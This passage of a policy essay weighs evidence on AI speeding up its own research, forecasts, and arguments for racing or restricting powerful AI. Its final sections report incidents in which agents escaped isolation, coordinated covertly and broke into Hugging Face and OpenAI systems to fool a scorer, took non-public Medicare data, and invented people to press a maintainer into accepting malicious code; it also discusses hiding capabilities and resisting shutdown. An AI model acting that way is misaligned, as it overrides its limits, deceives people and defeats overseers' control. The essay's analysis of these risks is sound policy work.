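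METR is also piloting a more direct measurement, a randomised experiment described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result compares two models on a single task, so it isn't directly comparable to the staff's estimates, which compare working with AI to working without it.

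### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through more training compute and better software (algorithms and designs). AI speeds up only the software part, so software has to advance perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at around tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speed-up.

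Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such numbers hard to believe. He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A sevenfold gain in labour multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. A company with that gain could lose 91% of its computing power for experiments and still progress as fast as it did without AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept that trade.

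OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the latest AI, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 by the same formula. But OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 excludes GPT-5.2's own contribution. The two companies' staff may also differ. The true figure, on which many forecasts depend, seems likely to be somewhere between 1.3 and 12.

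Tadepalli's other, stronger objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers got faster would want to give them more chips to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he calculates that counting those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. How to divide the credit is partly an accounting choice, since the extra chips would be less useful without the faster researchers. The division still matters for the future, because a developer can copy a model in minutes but has to wait for manufacturers to make more chips.

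### Two tests of research taste that seem to disagree

If judgement is people's last advantage over models, the speed of the loop depends on how soon models acquire it. Researchers call it *taste*, and two tests of it from 2026 appear to contradict each other.

Sherburn (2026) reports in *TasteVal* that the best model has better research taste than human experts. TasteVal has eight open-ended AI research tasks, each with a fixed problem. The model designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model uses the results to design more, for up to 40 hours on a high-end chip or 120 hours in all. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. A model that matches that standard with half the compute is counted as having twice the taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average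 cost. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small.

This measure has doubled every three months for frontier models since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The pace of improvement in final scores, however, has not changed. Both can be true if scores level off as a task goes on. An expert might need half the allotted computing to gain the last two points, so a model that does slightly better from the start can save a great deal of computing even if its final score is only slightly higher.

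Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found models well behind people at judging research proposals. They had Claude write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements and revise the scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly. Claude Fable 5 picked the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for chance. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable may have been barely better than chance.

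The two tests measure different kinds of judgement. TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on and feedback from every experiment. TASTE tests judgement of whether a project is worth starting at all, with no feedback and no correct answer beyond what experts prefer. Developers can train a model by trial and error much more easily on tasks like TasteVal's than on tasks like TASTE's.

Hall and Myers (2026) found the same split in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they report that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern. It gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions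 but fell far behind on concrete approaches. IdeaTaste and TASTE both score proposals by their agreement with people, so a brilliant proposal that no expert would have thought of would score badly on either.

This gap matters for safety because, on present evidence, AI would speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Much capabilities research has a score that a computer can check, but deciding whether a safety project is promising often does not. Baig and colleagues built their test partly because people may need AI to do safety research if automated capabilities research starts to outpace them.

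### What forecasters now expect

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a *superhuman AI researcher* as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human team without it. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

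The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). Shane Legg gave his estimate in November, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026), and The Free Press Journal reported Demis Hassabis's estimate in October. These forecasts are easy to confuse, but each is about a different kind of AI.

| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
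|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Legg | Minimal AGI: what most people can typically do | Provisionally 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |

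Only the AI Futures Project has published a detailed case that depends on the loop. It extrapolates several trends separately, including research taste, staff estimates of their own speed-up and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do. Most of these extrapolations have the superhuman researcher arriving between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because several of the methods start from figures that Anthropic supplied or that METR derived from Anthropic's data. If those figures are too high, the forecasts that use them will all be too early.

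The group's record gives some reason for caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. At the time, their model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be as fast by November as METR's assessment now implies. They were right to revise the model after it failed so badly, but that failure also makes it a shaky basis for a precise new date.

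Tadepalli objects most to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. METR's evidence concerns AI research, where a computer can score many results within hours. Getting better at medicine, management or law may require data that only the outside world can supply, and even if a model could redesign itself overnight, biology experiments would still take as long as cells take to grow. The AI Futures Project treats the step from AI research to all other fields as one more milestone of AI research, and METR's assessment has no evidence for or against that view.

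### Can the loop outrun its limits?

AI research depends on experiments, which require chips. Anthropic itself says that chip manufacture, the electricity grid and the connections between chips could stall progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in both training compute and the human research workforce to slow, which would leave AI to make up the difference.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. In Greenblatt's formula it partly can, so 100 times the research labour with no extra chips would still make software progress about 12.6 times as fast (100^0.55). If some experiments are indispensable, Amdahl's law applies instead, and the supply of chips limits the pace however many AI researchers there are. TasteVal gives some support to Greenblatt's formula, since a model that needs half as many experiments has in effect doubled its supply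 of chips. But nobody has tested the formula with anything near a hundredfold increase in labour.

Diminishing returns also limit how much AI can speed up progress. Cotra notes that the supply of human researchers grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at the new pace. Accelerating further would require even more from AI, and Anthropic has sustained the faster pace for at most a year. Google's recent progress is weak evidence against a runaway lead. Its Gemini models nearly caught up with the leaders in November, although outsiders had thought its internal models were weaker. Tadepalli argues that this would be hard to explain if AI assistance determined who was ahead.

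There is now fairly good evidence that the loop exists, since AI does a large share of the work at a leading developer whose progress has probably sped up. Whether the loop can sustain itself is still a guess, and the answer affects which laws would work. If AI's own contribution is the main cause of the acceleration, a ban on self-improvement like the one Casar proposes has the right target. If experiments are the main constraint, Tadepalli argues, limits on research computing would work better, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how much of an idea came from a machine.

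## The argument for building it quickly

A government that expects powerful AI soon can try to speed up its development, slow it down or leave it alone. There are two arguments for speeding it up, one about prosperity and one about national strength. Politicians often combine them because both can justify the same policies, such as building a new power station, but they have different premises and different weaknesses.

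### Prosperity

Set out in steps, the prosperity argument is:

1. Powerful AI could arrive within a few years.
2. A shortage of intelligence is the main thing that slows science and economic growth.
3. The gains from ending that shortage will reach most people.
4. Delay costs more, in lives and income, than haste would.
5. Governments should therefore remove whatever holds the technology back.

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the fullest case for steps 2 and 3, but it doesn't argue for step 5. He thought market forces made the basic technology more or less inevitable, and gave this as a reason to spend his own time on the risks, which people can still change. Anyone who wants government help to go faster has to defend step 4 separately and explain why the market would be too slow without that help.

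Amodei's main example is biology. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. His list includes the gene-editing method CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He argues that a shortage of talent limits such discoveries. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Successful projects often started with little money or attention. Because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, a country of geniuses could pursue many at once.

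He concluded that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He thought this could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

The estimate of 100 years of progress in ten assumes that the rest of biology speeds up as much as the big discoveries do. If the big discoveries produce half of all progress, and the other half comes from ordinary laboratory work that continues at its old pace, ten years would bring 55 years of progress (50 from the first half and 5 from the second), which would still be extraordinary. Amodei replies that most of the other progress follows from the big discoveries.

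Besides the slow experiments, scarce data and human constraints already mentioned, he acknowledged limits from the laws of physics and from systems too chaotic to predict. He expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits in time, for instance by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on animals. So even by his account, step 2 is true of some fields and false of others, and slow physical steps are a large part of making a drug.

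Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work and researchers need thousands of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, but the conditions were unusually favourable. In a pandemic, enough people catch the disease within weeks to show whether a vaccine works, whereas testing a drug against ageing might take decades.

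He was less confident about economic growth, because intelligence doesn't solve corruption and weak institutions the way it might cure a disease. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which he wrote would take sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would take the full ten years to come close to China's level of roughly $13,000. The East Asian economies he cites as a precedent grew about 10% a year.

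### What the data of 2026 show

Scientists were among the first heavy users of AI, so their experience is a good test of whether intelligence is the bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. Nearly half used AI every day, and the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

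If a laboratory can test only ten ideas a month, it gains little when AI raises its supply of new ideas from ten a month to thirteen. It still tests ten, and its backlog grows by 36 ideas in a year. It can choose the best ten of the thirteen, but that helps only if somebody can tell which they are. The seven hours are also the scientists' own estimate, and Google sells such tools.

This is fairly strong evidence that step 2 is wrong about today's laboratories, but weaker evidence about powerful AI, because Amodei was describing a virtual biologist that also runs the experiments. Today's assistants mostly leave that to people. The White House anticipated the problem in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It warned that AI's predictions are "of little use if scientists cannot also increase the scale of experimentation", and proposed investment in automated laboratories. *America's AI Action Plan*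 (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out much of the plan's text with comments from the center's researchers.

The wider economy shows no clear acceleration yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. That is at the low end of its range over the past two years and near the average since the late 1940s. The economy grew faster that quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3%, but Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the latest upward revision partly to investment in the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to national output even if using it makes nobody more productive.

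Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity and economic growth differ enormously. One of the lowest is Daron Acemoglu's in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years, 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, 14.4%, to get a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Briggs and Kodnani (2023), of Goldman Sachs, estimated in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* that AI could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, considered world growth about ten times faster than today's, or around 30% a year, which would make the economy nearly 14 times as large after ten years. They found this plausible if AI can replace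 human labour broadly, but did not think the evidence justified high confidence.

Much of this disagreement is about AI rather than economics. Acemoglu based his 4.6% on studies of what the models of 2023 could do and how much of that would be worth paying for. If AI assisted with half of all tasks and cut their cost by 30%, his method would give a gain of 15% over ten years, or about 1.4% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu assume systems that can do nearly everything a worker can. Productivity growth of 2.1% is compatible with both forecasts, because nobody has yet deployed the systems that the higher one is about. It does count against claims that AI has already transformed the economy. Some optimists answer that new technology always takes years to show up in the statistics, but that is hard to reconcile with promises of quick gains.

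Step 3 has the least support. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Pay can still rise as labour's share falls. If national income grew by 10% while the share fell from 52% to 50%, workers would earn nearly 6% more in total. The share has also drifted down since the 1970s, so AI can't be the whole cause. But one would expect a fall if AI were replacing workers, and the fall gives no reason to think that the gains will spread by themselves.

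Amodei now has similar worries. In June 2026 he warned that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He proposed insurance for people who have to take a worse-paid job, tax incentives for firms that keep their staff, and long-term income support if demand for labour fell permanently. With these additions, step 3 becomes a prediction about what governments will do once the money is available.

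The White House promised in the Action Plan that AI would complement Americans' work, not replace it. That is a reasonable hope for AI that works as an assistant. But a system with all four properties in Anthropic's definition could do most office jobs from start to finish, and employers would decide whether it complemented workers or replaced them.

### National strength

The other argument doesn't need the gains to spread, or even to be large in total, because it is about who gets them first:

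1. The first country with powerful AI will gain a large military and economic lead.
2. It can keep that lead for long enough to matter.
3. A democracy would do less harm with the lead than an autocracy.
4. Democracies should therefore get there first and hold their rivals back.

Amodei called this an "entente strategy" in a 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build quickly, and delay its adversaries. It would then offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported it, until even its rivals were better off joining. By June 2026 he was comparing a country with powerful AI to Second World War marines and its opponent to medieval swordsmen. He thought the comparison might hold even if the opponent had AI that was three years behind.

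The comparison is hard to reconcile with his own forecasts. The marines' technology was about five centuries ahead of the swordsmen's. In biology, the field where he has made his case in most detail, he predicted that each year of powerful AI would bring roughly ten years of progress. At that rate, a three-year lead would amount to about 30 years of progress, and marines of 1945 would be facing soldiers of 1915, who had machine guns and heavy artillery. The marines would still probably win, but a country can't use a better drone design until a factory has made the drones. The comparison works best for cyberattack, because the weapon is software, which a country can copy in seconds.

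For step 3, Amodei points to the risk of repression. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army of drones might remove that check. AI could also analyse everyone's messages and movements at once, so a dictatorship that had it might never fall. He accepts that a democratic government could misuse the same tools, so he wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons at home and new limits on surveillance. Step 3 therefore depends partly on laws that the United States has not yet passed.

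In a milder version of the argument, AI is more like a telephone network than a weapon. The White House argued in the Action Plan that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. On that view, the United States wins by getting other countries to use American chips and models. Amodei regards this thinking as left over from the internet era, and thinks AI is closer to nuclear weapons. The disagreement matters for export policy, because a country that fears AI could be a decisive weapon will want to keep the chips it would otherwise sell abroad to win customers.

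### From the arguments to policies

Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations in March 2025, and the Action Plan followed in July.

| Policy | Anthropic, March 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Faster permits, federal land for data centres, a stronger grid |
| Chips | Tighter export limits, agreements against smuggling | Better enforcement, limits on chip-making parts, more exports to allies |
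| Security at AI companies | Intelligence sharing, faster clearances, new standards | Government help against hackers and insiders |
| Government use | AI wherever staff handle text, images, audio or video | Access for all staff whose work could benefit |
| Testing for security risks | A stronger federal testing capacity | Federal evaluations in partnership with developers |

Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts, and that several developers would each need power for training and for serving customers. Its target of 50 gigawatts, running all year, would produce 438 terawatt-hours, around a tenth of the electricity the United States uses annually. Janet Egan of CNAS compares the target to about 24 Hoover Dams and gives 2028 as Anthropic's date for it. She also warns that lawsuits can delay large energy projects even after the government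 has sped up the permits, and her colleague Emily Kilcrease notes that tariffs could cancel out some of the benefit. Anthropic argued for the power stations mainly on strategic grounds. Without them, it said, American developers might move to authoritarian countries that offered cheap energy, where the host government could steal or seize their models.

The same reasoning supports protecting model weights from theft. A rival that stole them would get a model trained on the chips that export controls had kept from it. To prevent this, Anthropic wanted AI companies and intelligence agencies to exchange warnings, and asked for technical standards that would keep weights encrypted even while a model was running.

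Government adoption could serve either argument, by shortening the wait for veterans' medical appointments or by helping the armed forces. It would also make the federal government an enormous customer for companies like Anthropic, so they would stand to gain financially from a proposal to add AI to "every instance" of a common kind of office work.

Amodei's call for faster drug approval, in his June essay, is part of the prosperity argument. A drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, and he expects a large number of good candidates to overwhelm it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting an AI prediction of a drug's toxicity in place of some animal tests. He also suggests wider use of surrogate endpoints, which are early signs used in place of the result patients care about. These signs can mislead regulators.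 In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared a protein from patients' brains, though the evidence that it slowed their decline was mixed. Its maker discontinued it in 2024. Better prediction could make such mistakes rarer, but regulators would need years of results to know whether it had.

Anthropic welcomed most of the Action Plan but objected that it did not require developers to publish their safety tests. It also opposed the administration's decision that July to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The H20 is weaker than the best chips for the early stages of training, but its fast memory makes it very good at generating text. That is useful for training too, because developers now train models partly by having them generate huge numbers of attempted answers. Anthropic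 argued that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory, and that selling it would relieve China's worst shortage.

People who favour selling chips to China reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and fund the next generation of American chips. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS similarly argues that if the United States alone restricts sales of chip-making equipment, foreign competitors will take those sales, and American firms will lose money they would have spent on research. On dependence, Anthropic answers that China will pursue self-reliance whatever it can buy. That seems likely, but it doesn't address the lost revenue.

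*America's AI Action Plan* differs from Amodei on a point that has had less attention. The White House wrote that the bottleneck is often the slow adoption of AI by large organisations, not a lack of good models. The plan's summary attributes growth, jobs and scientific advances to the uses of technology. If that is right, training hospital staff to use existing systems might do more for prosperity than getting the next model six months sooner.

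In late 2026, the White House still holds that America must win, but it mentions risk more than it did. Its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes America's lead to talent and to a refusal to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation". It also acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. On 29 September, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, and technology executives signed a separate accord, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

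A new task force has 120 days to recommend a policy. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that its co-chair, Scott Kupor, summed up the aim as "we need to win" and argued that fixed rules could become obsolete immediately. She describes an administration divided between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has encouraged some oversight, including voluntary reviews of new models, and others who fear that any regulation would slow developers down. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) reports criticism that Washington increasingly depends on private firms to assess and control powerful systems. Like Kupor, Amodei wants the country to lead, but he now favours compulsory testing.

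### How long would a lead last?

The best evidence on step 2 of the national argument is how far followers are behind the leaders. Raschka (2026) compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, where a lead may matter most, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months.

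Those gaps are much shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a country with a three-year lead would have agents that can finish tasks about 1,000 times as long as its rivals' agents can. With a seven-month lead, the tasks would be nearly four times as long, and with a three-month lead, less than twice as long. An army whose opponents are a few months behind has an advantage, but a much smaller one than it would have over swordsmen.

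Open weights also make it harder to deny AI to a rival. The White House nevertheless encourages American companies to publish weights, because foreign firms and universities tend to build on whatever is freely available. This policy makes sense if American AI becomes more valuable as more people use it, but much less sense if AI is mainly a weapon that rivals could use too.

Defenders of the argument have three good replies. The leading American companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, so the true gap is wider than the public one. A country that downloads a model still needs chips to run millions of copies of it. And if progress speeds up, a constant gap in months becomes a growing gap in ability. If the length of the tasks that agents can finish doubled every 1.8 months, a three-month lead would mean finishing tasks more than three times as long. Amodei credits export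 controls with much of America's present lead, and supports two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, which he considers a good first step towards tightening them. Nobody can observe how close China would be without the controls, but a three-month gap after several years of them suggests that they slow a determined rival without stopping it.

### Does racing make everyone less safe?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue against the idea of a decisive lead in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in the same month as Anthropic's letter. They argue that if the lead would be as large as its supporters claim, no rival could safely allow it. A government that saw another country close to superintelligence would hack the project, corrupt its training runs or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual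 assured destruction. A crash programme would therefore risk provoking an attack that ended it. If the programme succeeded but its owners lost control of the system, every country would suffer, including the winner.

They oppose rushing to gain a monopoly, but they still want the United States to compete. They recommend making more chips at home and keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and hostile states, which overlaps with Anthropic's list.

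The theory's weakness is that AI progress is hard to see. A missile test shows up on radar, but a better training method could spread through ordinary data centres without anyone abroad noticing. A rival might therefore strike too late or over a false alarm. The more AI speeds up its own development, the less time the rival would have to decide whether to strike.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the wider objection to racing. Suppose that by racing, a country raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, but also raises the chance of a disaster that hits everyone from 2% to 10%. Racing cuts the risk of coming second by 20 percentage points and increases the risk of disaster by 8, so it is worthwhile only if coming second would be at least 40% as bad as the disaster. If the country's rival then races as well, its chance of being first falls back to 50%, but the extra danger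 remains. Both countries would prefer that neither had raced, but neither would gain by stopping alone.

Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would mean permanent tyranny can accept all this and still race, but someone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone will not. Amodei tries to avoid this choice. His January 2026 essay argues that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build more carefully. On this reasoning, the better export controls work, the less reason there is to hurry. This is the most persuasive form of the national argument, but a three-month buffer is much shorter than the extra year or two he would like to have for safety.

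The alternative is to reach an agreement with the rival, and in 2026 the United States and China began to talk. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said both countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this.

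Supporters of speed can say that China agreed to talks because the United States was ahead, and that slowing down would remove that reason to negotiate. Critics can answer that the two governments evidently share a fear of losing control, which a race makes worse. The talks have so far done little to settle this disagreement. An incident channel lets each country warn the other about an accident, but it does not limit what either builds.

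## The argument for restricting or banning it

People who want governments to restrict or ban powerful AI make two separate arguments. One is that people could lose control of it. The other is that people will control it well enough, but some will use it to attack others. A law that addresses one of these dangers may do little about the other.

The loss-of-control argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will exceed people.
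2. They will be able to act on their own conclusions.
3. Nobody can yet ensure that they pursue what people intend.
4. Competition will push developers to build them regardless.

If all four premises are true, people could end up unable to direct, correct or stop systems more capable than they are. The argument doesn't depend on the premises being certain. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, and treats the four as independent, gets 24% for the conclusion. At 40% each, the result is 2.6%, a risk no aviation regulator would accept for a new aircraft. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes people out at 10 to 20%. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes him among its findings. Such figures are personal judgements, and there is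 no record of past cases to check them against.

### Will AI exceed people where it matters?

The obvious objection is that AI models have uneven abilities. Models that prove famous theorems still fail at a research assistant's everyday work, so AI may be a long way from surpassing humans in general.

Supporters of restrictions reply that a system could escape supervision if it beat its supervisors at finding software faults, hiding its activity and persuading people, even if it were mediocre at everything else. Large numbers of fast copies could also do more in a night than a security team can review in a month. Uneven abilities do give the supervisors some help, because a system that is brilliant at hacking may give itself away through poor judgement.

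### Could people simply switch it off?

AI runs on machines that people own and can unplug. Until robots improve a great deal, it will also depend on people to run power stations and chip factories.

A January 2026 briefing by the UK House of Lords Library explains why an off switch may not be enough, distinguishing two ways of losing control. In *passive* loss of control, people stop supervising the system. Its decisions may be too fast or complicated to follow, its users may trust it too much, or a firm may automate more than it can oversee because its rivals have. A bank that had handed all its payments to AI could still turn the system off, but it could then no longer operate as a bank. In *active* loss of control, the system itself undermines supervision, for example by hiding what it can do during a test, so a switch helps only if somebody notices in time.

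The briefing reported that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a serious risk.

### Why would it pursue the wrong goal?

In his 2014 book, Bostrom makes two claims against the common expectation that a highly intelligent machine will also be wise, or will at least see that hurting people is wrong.

The first is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding means to an end. A programmer can make a chess program play to lose by changing one sign in its code. The program will then search for bad moves as skilfully as it once searched for good ones, and making it more skilful would not change its goal back to winning.

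The second is *instrumental convergence*. Some steps, such as getting resources, staying in operation and keeping the goal unchanged, are useful for very different final goals. Bostrom imagines a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. More metal, money and electricity would help it do this, and being turned off would stop it. It would therefore have a reason to resist being turned off, even if it did not fear death or dislike people.

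Both claims are plausible, but they establish less than campaigners sometimes suppose. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent system could have a terrible goal, but that doesn't mean anyone is likely to build one. Developers train models on human writing and reward helpful behaviour rather than picking goals at random. Instrumental convergence is also weaker for modest goals, since an agent that has to book a flight for under £200 gains nothing from taking control of infrastructure.

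Defenders of the argument reply that developers can reward only what they can measure, which may not be what they want. An agent that learns to satisfy the scorer behaves like one that learns to do the job until it gets a chance to cheat. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote at the end of August 2026 that "no lab has a robust solution" to such problems, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

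Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, goes further in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House. He writes that nobody will control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. Perez's statement that the problem is unsolved is good evidence for the third premise, but nobody has shown Sobel's stronger claim that current methods cannot solve it.

### Would developers really carry on?

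Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the heads of American AI companies agree that progress may soon need to slow, but that none of them can risk slowing down alone. According to the moratorium bill, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei gave a similar answer about other countries.

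However, companies do sometimes stop. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused an unreleased model in July after it escaped its test environment. Lawsuits and lost customers also give firms a reason to be careful.

But a company gives up much less by pausing one model for a while than by leaving the race. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the two sponsors list earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt development if it outran their safeguards, and complain that none has taken meaningful steps to keep them. A private promise is weak because the company that made it also decides whether the condition has been met.

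### What happened in the summer of 2026

Three incidents gave the argument its first real evidence from outside a laboratory exercise.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later OpenAI said that the intruders were its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The agents got round the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

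Cotra, one of three outside investigators, reports that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but that they found ways to exchange messages and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI says the breach did not affect its customers' data.

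The agents could already work out the answers to their test. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had found the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to look for ways to fool the scorer.

On 19 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and told the Australian agency in charge on 10 September. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls the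 incident "completely unacceptable" but says its direct effects were minor.

In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested seven models on hacking exercises. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off some safety filters. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

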